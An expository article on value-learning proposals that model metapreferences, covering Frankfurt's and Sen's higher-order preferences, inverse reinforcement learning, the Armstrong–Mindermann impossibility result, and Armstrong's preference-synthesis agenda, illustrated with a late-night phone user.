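# Value-learning proposals that model metapreferences explicitly

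## Preferences about preferences, and what value learning tries to recover

Value learning tries to have an AI system work out what a person wants and act on it. Most methods treat a person's wants as a single layer, in which some things are better for the person and others worse, and the system has to find out which. But people also have preferences about their own preferences, called metapreferences (often written "meta-preferences"). A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. A handful of proposals in AI alignment represent metapreferences separately in what the system learns.

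A person lies in bed at half past midnight scrolling through short videos, with the alarm set for seven. When a friend brings up the scrolling, the person says they wish they did not want to do it. In the morning, tired, they tell their phone's assistant to lock the app from eleven that night.

At half past midnight, the phone user prefers another video to sleep. This is an object-level preference, meaning a preference about the world or one's own actions rather than about preferences. Their preference for being rested at work is also object-level. Their wish not to want the videos is a metapreference, because it is about their preference for videos. Endorsement is a person's approval, at this higher level, of one of their own preferences. The phone user endorses wanting to be rested but does not endorse wanting the videos. Saying that this person "doesn't really want" to scroll blurs these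 distinctions.

Mistakes are a separate case because they come from false beliefs. If the phone user thinks it is still twenty past eleven, or that videos help them fall asleep, they will put the phone down once the belief is corrected, with no change in their preferences. A phone user who knows the time and how tomorrow will feel, but carries on anyway, faces a temptation, a pull towards an option that they would rather not choose when they judge in advance. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) treats temptation as a temporary shift in preference. In a similar example from the paper, someone plans to stream a single episode during a coffee break, watches it, and then comes to prefer a second. On that account, the person at half past midnight really does prefer the video at that moment, so calling the choice an error requires a reason to side with the person at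 noon against the same person at night.

The request for a lock is a commitment choice because it removes one of the person's own later options. Strictly, it is a choice about tonight rather than a metapreference, though the two are easy to confuse, and it could have various motives. The phone user might dislike being someone who craves videos, or might not mind the craving and only want to be awake for a meeting. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The two instructions alone don't settle whether the assistant should hold her to the first or respect the second.

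### Where the second layer comes from

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), where he asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures. According to course notes from Pomona College on his argument, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor wants to have a desire without wanting it to move him to act. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you a second-order volition, and he holds that having such volitions, rather than being rational, is what makes a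 creature a person.

Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. He counts all non-human animals and young children as wantons, along with some adults. A wanton may reason well and may have conflicting desires, but it does not care which of them it acts on.

Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants that desire to lose. The wanton addict never considers whether it should. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would not change it. All three take the drug, and could take it equally often, yet Frankfurt describes their freedom differently. For him, a person has free will when their will conforms to their second-order volitions and they are free to have the will they want. The unwilling addict lacks this and can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him. The willing addict also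 lacks it, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought of the craving, but he takes it "freely and of his own free will". Frankfurt therefore needed second-order desires to explain free will, and in particular why anyone would value it.

Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, took up the addict in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), and what he wanted was a way of writing the conflict down. In Jeffrey's decision theory the things a person ranks are propositions. That the phone user prefers videos to sleep is itself a proposition, so it can stand on one side of a further preference. Write V for the videos, S for sleep and > for "is preferred to". The phone user's state is then:

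V > S, and (S > V) > (V > S).

The line is consistent because its second formula ranks two states of the person's own mind, rather than V and S themselves. Asserting both "V > S" and "S > V" would be a contradiction. The same notation can also express higher levels, such as preferences among preferences among preferences.

Jeffrey's account faces a difficulty, though. If a person ranks having one preference against having another by the same standard they use to rank everything else, it can seem that they ought to favour the preferences they already have, since those lead them to what they now prefer. Under some plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent always would. The unwilling addict could not then be described consistently in Jeffrey's terms, and preferences about preferences would need their own standard, separate from the ordinary ranking of outcomes.

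The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether a single preference ordering can reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually choose, as economic theory assumes. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he remarks that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". His paper *Rational Fools* (1977) separates two ways in which people depart from self-interest. Sympathy is helping someone because their distress upsets you, so that you gain as well, while commitment is helping even though you expect to be worse off for it. Sen argued that commitment calls for a richer structure than one ranking, and proposed metarankings, which are rankings of rankings.

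One ordering of the phone user's possible evenings might describe what they do, another what would be best for their health, and a third what would be fair to the partner whom the screen keeps awake. A metaranking ranks these orderings, say from more to less moral. It can therefore represent someone who acts on one ordering while ranking another above it. Sen wanted metarankings to model moral commitment, and self-control was at most one application.

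Frankfurt and Sen mean different things by higher-level preferences, and the difference matters for everything that follows. Frankfurt's belong to the person and mark which desires are theirs, while Sen's can encode a morality. A machine that learns "metapreferences" from someone who says "I ought not to want this" could be picking up either kind, or only something the person's mother used to tell them.

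It is also not obvious that second-order desires should override first-order ones. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are simply more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special authority. There is also a risk of regress, since if second-order desires judge first-order ones, something should presumably judge the second-order ones. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series without arbitrariness by identifying decisively with one of their desires, but a critic can ask why that identification escapes scrutiny. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, approaches the question through psychology. Many people who hear about Sandra, a heroin addict who wishes that she did not crave the drug, feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe also considers a reversed version of the story and, as his title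 indicates, rejects the usual explanation that second-order desires account for this judgment. Another reversal would be a man who was raised to believe that rest is laziness, and who wants to spend Sunday in the garden but wishes he did not want to. Few of his friends would say that the wish reflects his true self.

### Reward, policy and planner

None of these three tried to build a procedure that recovers the layers from data. Economists have since moved some way in that direction. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) formalises part of Sen's critique and looks for alternatives to the usual axiom that links choices to preferences. Value learning has the recovery problem in its purest form, because a machine starts with only its observations and its designers' assumptions.

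The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for the person. A policy is a full description of what the person would do in every situation. In the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, the world moves from one state to another with probabilities that depend on the action, and as Carroll and colleagues set it out, the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards,

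E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ],

where each term scores one step: the state at the start, the action, and the state it led to.

A planner maps a person's reward function to their policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and limits. A perfect planner turns any reward function into the best policy for it. A planner that ignores everything after the next ten minutes turns the same reward function into quite different behaviour. For example, two people can value sleep equally, but one is still awake at half past midnight while the other is asleep, only because their planners differ.

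In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches behaviour, assumes some planner, and searches for the reward function that would have produced that behaviour. Standard IRL is "flat", meaning that it assumes a single layer of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to the economists' notion of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices directly show what they prefer. The paper also identifies the assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, where people compare outputs and the system fits a reward function to the comparisons. The word "preference" makes it easy to confuse what people choose with what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both comparative evaluation and choice ranking among its ordinary meanings, and the two can differ.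 Someone watching a video on their phone at midnight might rank it first in choice but judge it, at least by morning, to be the worse way to spend the hour.

The strictest version of IRL assumes that people choose optimally. Since nobody does, most work uses a softer model called Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

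P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is the value of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a person values another video at 2 and sleep at 1. With β = 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the person picks the video about 73% of the time. With β = 0, they pick each option half the time. With β = 5, they pick the video more than 99% of the time, and as β grows without limit, the model approaches the strict one.

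Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the formula has some theoretical support. One can derive it as the distribution that fits certain facts about observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible, or from a model in which working out the best choice takes energy. It is also convenient, since researchers have applied it to comparisons between options, to whole policies and even to sentences people say.

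With two options and any β above zero, the model implies that the option a person chooses more often is the one they value more. It can therefore account for occasional mistakes, but not for a person who does what is worse for them most nights.

### What a flat learner makes of the phone user

In a hypothetical 30-day period, the phone user scrolls past midnight on 27 nights and asks for the lock on 27 mornings. The assistant only records these requests for now, so the app stays open.

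A flat learner that observes only the choices made at night finds odds of 9 to 1 in favour of scrolling. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting value gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 units in favour of the videos. With β fixed at 2, it would be 1.1, and the choices made at night aren't enough to determine β. An assistant acting on this estimate would have no reason to lock anything, and might have reason to silence the messages that interrupt the scrolling.

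If the learner is also given the morning requests, and treats each request as a choice between an evening with videos and an evening without, it counts 30 requests for videos (27 at night and 3 in the morning) and 30 for sleep (3 at night and 27 in the morning). The best-fitting difference in value is therefore zero. The learner infers that the phone user is indifferent and has chosen at random twice a day for a month, although their behaviour is very regular.

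A reward function that depends on both the time of day and the act itself fits the choices very well, with 54 of the sixty supporting it. Under this function, asking for a lock is good in the morning and scrolling is good at night. An assistant that maximizes this reward accepts the request for a lock in the morning and opens the app again at eleven at night.

The phone user's own words do not solve the flat learner's problem either. The noisy-choice model extends to language, so the learner can interpret "I wish I didn't want to", but only as further evidence that the user prefers sleep to videos. It does not record that the user is describing a desire and disowning it.

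The obvious fix is a better planner. If the designers tell the learner that people give in to temptation, it can treat the nights as lapses and the mornings as the better guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the planner needs some addition of this kind because people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. They respond to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge high and low probabilities. Designers can write a list of known biases into the model, at the risk of leaving out an important one, or have the machine learn the biases along with the values. Models of temptation take the first approach, with some success. The second faces impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), which show that observed behaviour fits incompatible pairs of planner and reward function equally well, including one in which the person is trying to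 get the worst outcome they can.

Adding a second layer for metapreferences is a different sort of repair. The learner could then record that the phone user wants the videos at night, that they disown this want, and that the lock is perhaps evidence of the disowning, without having to explain any of the three away. But metapreferences are harder to observe than object-level preferences, which usually show up in what people do, so it is unclear what extra data the second layer needs and whether anyone can collect it without asking leading questions. The harder question is whether the second layer settles what the person wants, or whether the learner now has to infer two things instead of one and needs a further assumption about which of them counts.

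## Why behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants

A learner that watched the phone user for long enough could predict what they do every night and morning and still be unable to determine what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves this even for a learner that is given the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never come up, and how their surroundings respond to each action. This learner has nothing more to gain from observation, and its only remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function and a planner.

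A planner p and a reward function R form a decomposition of the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those values and that way of planning would behave exactly as this person does. In the paper, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy assigns exactly one action to each situation. The requirement of one action per situation is less restrictive than it looks, because a situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far.

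The first theorem is that for any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced it.

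Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial, and the planner in it is an absurd account of a person. But the behaviour itself gives no grounds for rejecting it. In terms of probability, a learner that wants to know how well R explains the behaviour has to compute

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. It cannot do this without P(p), a view about how likely each planner is before any data arrive.

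### Three reasons why a reward function can stay hidden

Researchers already knew of two other, milder reasons why behaviour can fail to determine a reward function. One is rescaling, since doubling every reward, or raising each by the same amount, does not change the best policy. This ambiguity is harmless because the person's ranking of the options also stays the same, and a machine would act identically with either reward function.

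Another is that the observer has seen too few environments. Suppose the observer knows that the phone user plans perfectly, but has only ever seen them in a bare bedroom. The user might like the videos, or might just want something to look at until they fall asleep. If someone leaves a novel on the bedside table, a perfect planner's next choice will help to show which. Each new environment eliminates some reward functions, and on Armstrong and Mindermann's account of earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016), watching optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics removes this ambiguity. (The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead to outcomes.)

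More observation helps only when the observer already knows how the person's values lead to their actions. Suppose the observer no longer knows that the phone user plans perfectly, and the user ignores the novel and opens the app. They may prefer videos to novels, or they may have reached for the phone out of habit. The observer can try a hundred more bedrooms, but each one only adds more behaviour, and some planner will always account for it. One can also treat all hundred bedrooms as situations within a single larger environment, and the theorem then applies to that environment just as it did to the bare bedroom.

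The same is true of what people say. The phone user says "If I had more sense I'd be asleep" in a certain situation, so the remark is part of the policy. Depending on the planner we assume, it could be sincere, polite or a reflex.

### Five accounts of the same behaviour

In a simplified version of the example, there are two situations, half past midnight and the next morning, and two actions, opening the app and locking it. The phone user opens the app every night and locks it every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy perfectly but that nobody would accept as a description of a person. The table applies them to the phone user and adds a more sensible pair and its mirror image.

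| Pair | Night, open | Night, lock | Morning, open | Morning, lock | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Opens at night and locks in the morning, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Temptation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the better action in the morning and the worse one at night |
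| Temptation, mirrored | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the better action at night and the worse one in the morning |

All five produce the same behaviour. In the indifferent pair, the person wants nothing and simply goes through a routine. In the greedy pair, whatever they do is good because they do it, so a machine acting on this account would preserve their habits for ever and count any change as a loss. In the anti-greedy pair, everything they do is bad, and they find the worst option without fail. They lose one unit of value at every decision, and a machine that believed this would try to bring about the opposite of whatever they chose. (The paper gives the regret here as −1 per step, but by its own definition of regret it is +1.)

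The temptation pair is closer to what the phone user's friends would say. The user would rather have the app locked at all hours, acts on this in the morning and fails to at night. Reversing the sign of the rewards and adjusting the planner to match gives a user who would rather have the app open at all hours. They get what they want at night, but every morning something, perhaps guilt, makes them act against it. This description would suit the man whose upbringing taught him that rest is laziness, and the phone user's behaviour is consistent with it.

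Any account that explains a person's behaviour π by a planner p and a reward function R has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A machine that sets out to serve the person uses only the reward function, so it would pursue opposite goals depending on which account it adopted.

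### How badly a machine could do

Suppose that a machine has to act for the person without knowing their reward function. Its regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy it follows, both by the person's true reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied machines that receive only a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible across all policies and reward functions.

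Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when a machine follows policy π′ and the person has reward function R. Then M = V(best, R) − V(π′, R). Now suppose the machine follows any policy π. If the person has reward function R, the machine's regret is V(best, R) − V(π, R). If the person has −R instead, all values change sign, so the machine's regret is at least V(π, R) − V(π′, R). These two regrets add up to at least M, so one of them must be at least M/2.

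When a machine makes a single choice between opening and locking the app, its largest possible regret is 2, from taking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine that always locks the app can incur the full 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, whichever action is better, and no policy can guarantee less. This is a worst-case bound, so a machine acting on a sensible guess may still usually do well, but knowing the person's behaviour perfectly does not protect it if the guess is wrong.

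### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

"No free lunch" theorems like this are common in machine learning and rarely worry anyone. They show that no method works if every hypothesis is equally likely, and the usual answer is to prefer simple hypotheses, following Occam's razor. One might hope that the same rule would favour "this person gives in to temptation at night" over "this person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine".

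Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the person's behaviour, whatever it may be. Running p on R gives the policy π, and this takes only a short instruction. A few more short instructions turn π into each of the degenerate pairs:

- for the indifferent pair, wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero;
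- for the greedy pair, give a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else, and attach a planner that looks for the largest number;
- for the anti-greedy pair, put a minus sign in front of both halves of the greedy pair.

The shortest program for a degenerate pair can therefore be only slightly longer than the shortest program for the simplest pair of all. If the extra instructions take at most c symbols, then

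K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest fitting pair) + c.

By the same reasoning, the complexities of the temptation pair and its mirror image differ by at most c. Adding two minus signs turns the pair into its mirror image, removing them turns it back, and each change takes at most c symbols.

Complexity depends on the programming language, so the proof needs an assumption about the language. One could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible account of the phone user and every other account takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, which means that none of the operations above (building the three degenerate pairs, or negating both halves of a pair) adds more than c to a pair's complexity. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify for a small c, since finding the largest number in a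 list takes only a loop and a comparison. How small c has to be is a matter of judgement, and nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

They have proved that in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit and each pair is about as simple as its mirror image. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this informally because they have no formal definition of "sensible". They call a pair sensible if it agrees with human judgements about who is being irrational and when, and defining that precisely would come close to solving the whole problem.

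Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to classify this effect as a mistake, but not a higher offer for better chocolate. It also has to specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information, since their regret is the same at every step.

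They add that people can see the same behaviour and disagree about how rational it is. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. A decomposition of behaviour into values and rationality therefore reflects the person who made it as well as the person it describes. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour, but have not found one.

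None of this quite establishes the conjecture. The sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If the human brain contains something like goals and something like planning, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might compute both along the way. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because it would have to contain that program plus a few extra instructions. This would require a description of the choices to already contain almost all the information about which of them are mistakes, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

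The result about mirror images does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the temptation pair were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be at most c symbols longer, and a small change to the programming language could make the mirror image the shorter of the two. More data would not help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no evidence ever changes their relative probability. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions, but it matters for preferences because the machine goes on to act on the reward function. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* says that we ascribe preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better.

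### Other measures of simplicity

Program length ignores running time, so one could object that it is the wrong measure. To use the greedy pair, a computer has to work out what the person would do, and then do so again for each action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a penalty for running time to program length. The penalty does not count against the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. It also does not count against the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner can then detect that the reward only checks what the policy does, run the policy once and return the answer.

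Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two degenerate pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex is more promising, since it excludes all three pairs, but combinations of them can still meet the requirement. For example, using the indifferent pair at night and the greedy pair in the morning allows the complexity to be divided between planner and reward function in any proportion. The requirement also fails to exclude mirror images, because negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the balance almost unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann note that most suggestions of this sort come from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than from any understanding of planners and rewards.

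### The need for normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or an error, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is. People interpret one another's behaviour and often agree on who is making a mistake. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour alone.

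The paper expresses the hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough, with data to supply the rest. However, an assumption can easily be too weak. For example, the designers could assume that people do at least as well by their own values as they would by tossing a coin. This excludes the anti-greedy pair, but it excludes neither the temptation pair nor its mirror image, because the phone user makes one good choice out of two under each. The designers could separate these two by assuming that a request made in the morning is better evidence of what the person wants than an action at midnight, but that assumption contains most of what the learner was supposed to find out. The way a person reaches a decision may also provide evidence, as the paper's appendix illustrates with a game of poker.

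### What remains hidden when the designers supply the planner

Later work mostly concerns what happens once the designers have chosen a planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the three standard choices: perfect planning, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model of noisy choice called maximum causal entropy. They examine how much ambiguity remains if the planner is right and how large the errors become if it is wrong.

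If the planner is right and the machine acts in the same environment, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour under either of the noisy models rank every policy in the same order. Perfect planning reveals less, because seeing only the best policy does not show how the others compare. The remaining differences between reward functions take two forms. In "potential shaping", the person receives some reward early and loses it later, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also finds that behaviour leaves this difference unresolved for reward functions that depend only on the situation and the action. The other form moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average fixed.

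This second form causes trouble when the environment changes. Suppose the lock on the app works half the time, and the person values an attempt to lock it at 1 on average. Success and failure could each be worth 1, or success could be worth −9,999 and failure 10,001. The average is 1 either way, so the behaviour is the same. If an update makes the lock work 51% of the time, an attempt is still worth 1 in the first case but −199 in the second. The numbers are extreme, but they show why Skalse and Abate can prove that even a tiny change in the dynamics removes any guarantee. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

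This is again the problem of too few environments, and more environments help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in their dynamics, the learner's inferences will carry over to new environments, even if they never fully determine the reward function.

A wrong assumption about how the person plans is harder to deal with. Skalse and Abate show that a learner which assumes perfect planning tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. On the temptation account, the phone user in the 30-day record took the worse action on 27 nights, so they fail even this looser condition. If the learner is slightly wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor, the error in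 the inferred reward function can reach 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, about the difference expected between two unrelated reward functions.

These are worst cases, and some are more worrying than others. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can cause large errors, but the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all their options, and they accept that such people may be rare. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of the person could cause large errors, but a better model reduced them. Improving the planner is worthwhile in practice, even though no theorem guarantees that it will reduce the errors.

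The learner may get no warning that its planner is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly the policy a maximum-entropy planner would follow for some reward function. That reward function is well defined, but it need not be the person's own. The time-dependent reward function that fits the phone user's 30 days is an example.

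Two recent papers relax other assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can predict about an AI system in new conditions without knowing how the system represents the world. The same problem arises with people, whose beliefs can be as hard to recover as their rewards. Someone might scroll because they think it is still early, for example. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person who is still learning to act well, either as "no-regret", meaning that their average loss shrinks towards zero over time, or as approaching Boltzmann rationality. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and impossibility results for others.

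Assuming that people get better at getting what they want is more realistic than assuming that they are already good at it, but it is still a normative assumption. If someone still scrolls on their phone at half past midnight after ten years of doing so, a learner that assumes improvement must infer that they wanted to.

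## Armstrong's proposal: building one utility function from preferences and metapreferences

After helping to prove that behaviour cannot reveal what a person wants, Stuart Armstrong proposed examining the person's mental processes instead. In 2019 he published version 0.9 of a research agenda for combining one person's preferences and metapreferences into a single utility function. A utility function does the same job as a reward function, but here it scores whole states of the world, including their history and the person's state of mind. History must be included because some preferences, such as not speaking ill of the dead, depend on it.

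In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong divides his agenda into two parts. The first is finding the small mental models people use to judge things good or bad, and the second is combining those judgements. Armstrong thinks the first part matters more because it determines what the pieces of a person's preferences are, though people tend to have strong opinions about the second.

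### Reading a poker player's mind

*Poker example* restates the impossibility result using an ordinary person. Alice and Bob are in the last round of a hand of poker. Alice has four tens, and only one particular pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has raised, and she can call or fold. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose because she hopes to take Bob home and thinks that winning will put him in a good mood. She may go by the odds and expect to have the better hand, or go by Bob's confident manner and expect to have the worse one.

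| | Expects to have the better hand | Expects to have the worse hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

Whatever Alice does, two of the four accounts fit her behavior. Asking her may not help, since people have strong reasons to mislead others about poker and attraction. Giving her more options, such as a further raise, would help distinguish these four accounts but would also allow new ones. One reader of the post added that Alice may not know what she wants, and that if Bob does come home with her, she may decide afterwards that this was what she wanted.

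*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* then supposes that an observer can read the program Alice runs. The program estimates her chance of winning as

P(win) = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂,

where h₁ is her chance if Bob's hand is random, h₂ is her chance judging by Bob's behaviour, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much she relies on the first. She calls if P(win) is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. To put illustrative numbers on it, let h₁ be 0.99 and h₂ be 0.2. With a = 1 she calls, and with a = 0 she folds. Now reverse the inequality, so that she calls only when P(win) is below 0.5. With a = 1 she folds, and with a = 0 she calls. An onlooker cannot tell a player who trusts Bob's manner and wants to win from one who trusts the odds and wants to lose, because both fold. Someone who reads the program can tell them apart by the direction of the inequality.

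This only helps if differences inside a person's head count as differences in what they want. Armstrong makes this a normative assumption by taking preferences to be the judgements of better and worse that people make within their mental models. The assumption has some appeal. As he says in the interview, people who lie about what they want usually know they are lying, because what they say differs from what they are modelling.

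The observer also has to know what the program's variables stand for, which is the symbol-grounding problem. The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, since its value rises with the quality of Alice's cards on that board. But the program shows only that h₂ changes with Bob's manner. If Alice takes Bob for a skilled bluffer, h₂ could mean the opposite, in which case a fold that looked like an attempt to avoid losing money would be an attempt to lose it. According to the post, h₂ is probably an estimate of Bob's hand if it adjusts in the right direction each time he shows his cards.

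A second example in the same post is harder. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick "dolphin", but she picks "New York" because her model of his word associations is wrong. Suppose this model gets worse with every round. An observer could say that she is trying to lose and has an excellent model of Bob with a minus sign in front. To say instead that she is trying to win but playing badly, the observer would need to see that the faulty model is part of a larger one she uses whenever she meets or thinks about Bob.

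Armstrong generally treats grounding as prediction. An internal variable stands for being rich if an observer can use its value to predict whether the person is rich. Contrived variables, picked because they happen to correlate, must be ruled out; he calls picking them a kind of overfitting. He does not expect anyone to be able to read a brain like a poker program soon. Until then, he would rely on psychology, on brain scans to a limited extent, on what people say when they have no reason to lie, and on people's skill at guessing one another's thoughts. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes this line of work as very preliminary.

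### Collecting partial preferences

The synthesis combines partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations in one respect while the person holds everything else constant, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else in the universe affects it.

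A more formal definition separates the thing compared, y, from the background, z. A person partially prefers y⁺ to y⁻ if

(y⁻, z) ≺ (y⁺, z) for every background z in the model,

where ≺ means "is worse than". The backgrounds in the model are only the ones the person would ordinarily have in mind. When the phone user thinks "I'd be better off asleep", they have normal weeknights in mind, and the thought does not cover a night when their father is in hospital and might ring.

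Each partial preference also has a weight, which is its strength relative to the others. Metapreferences are included in the same way. "I wish I didn't want the videos" is also a judgement within a mental model, in this case a model of the person's own desires.

At any moment a person has only one or two such models in mind, so the machine has to ask about others, and a question can create the preference it was supposed to find. Armstrong therefore restricts the machine to one-step hypotheticals, which are questions that take the person a short way from their present situation without a long description that could sway them. The machine could ask, "Suppose the app had closed by itself at eleven. Would that have been better or worse?" It could not first show the person a ten-minute film about what lack of sleep does to the heart. The restriction also applies to conditional metapreferences,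 such as wanting to adopt any view for which one hears a convincing argument. If the machine acted on that metapreference without limits, it could keep giving the person arguments until they wanted something else.

The machine then lowers the weights for extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world of conscious plants, because people's concepts may not be coherent there. It also corrects for false beliefs. Armstrong's example is someone who wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected. The machine records the wishes to be happy and to be respected, and discourages the relationship if it would bring neither.

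The utility function describes the person at one moment, or over a short interval, so it depends on when they are asked. At half past midnight the phone user might give far more weight to the videos than they would at breakfast. Armstrong suggests averaging over a period. A short period gives momentary urges more influence, while a long one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. Kanwal and Tran instead treat preferences as layered and constantly changing, partly through contact with AI systems, and describe alignment as control over how those layers develop.

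### Combining the preferences

Armstrong wants the end product to be a utility function because utility functions are stable, though he does not claim that people have them. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose value for nothing, for example by paying to swap one thing for another and then paying again to swap back. Armstrong expects people who gain control over their own minds to remove such inconsistencies, and he would rather start from a stable synthesis than let preferences drift until they settle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the utility function format itself because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between minutes of video and hours of a partner's sleep, even if the phone user has no such rate.

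The synthesis begins by grouping similar partial preferences and extending each group to cover all situations. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become an aversion to violence and theft everywhere. Armstrong expected standard machine learning to do this, but Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI alignment debates, did not see how it could. Dai wrote that he values positive conscious experience but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having any. People try to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, which nobody knows how to program. Armstrong replied that this difficulty is part of the symbol grounding problem and agreed that machine learning cannot yet solve it. His reply moves the problem to an earlier step, which every later step still depends on.

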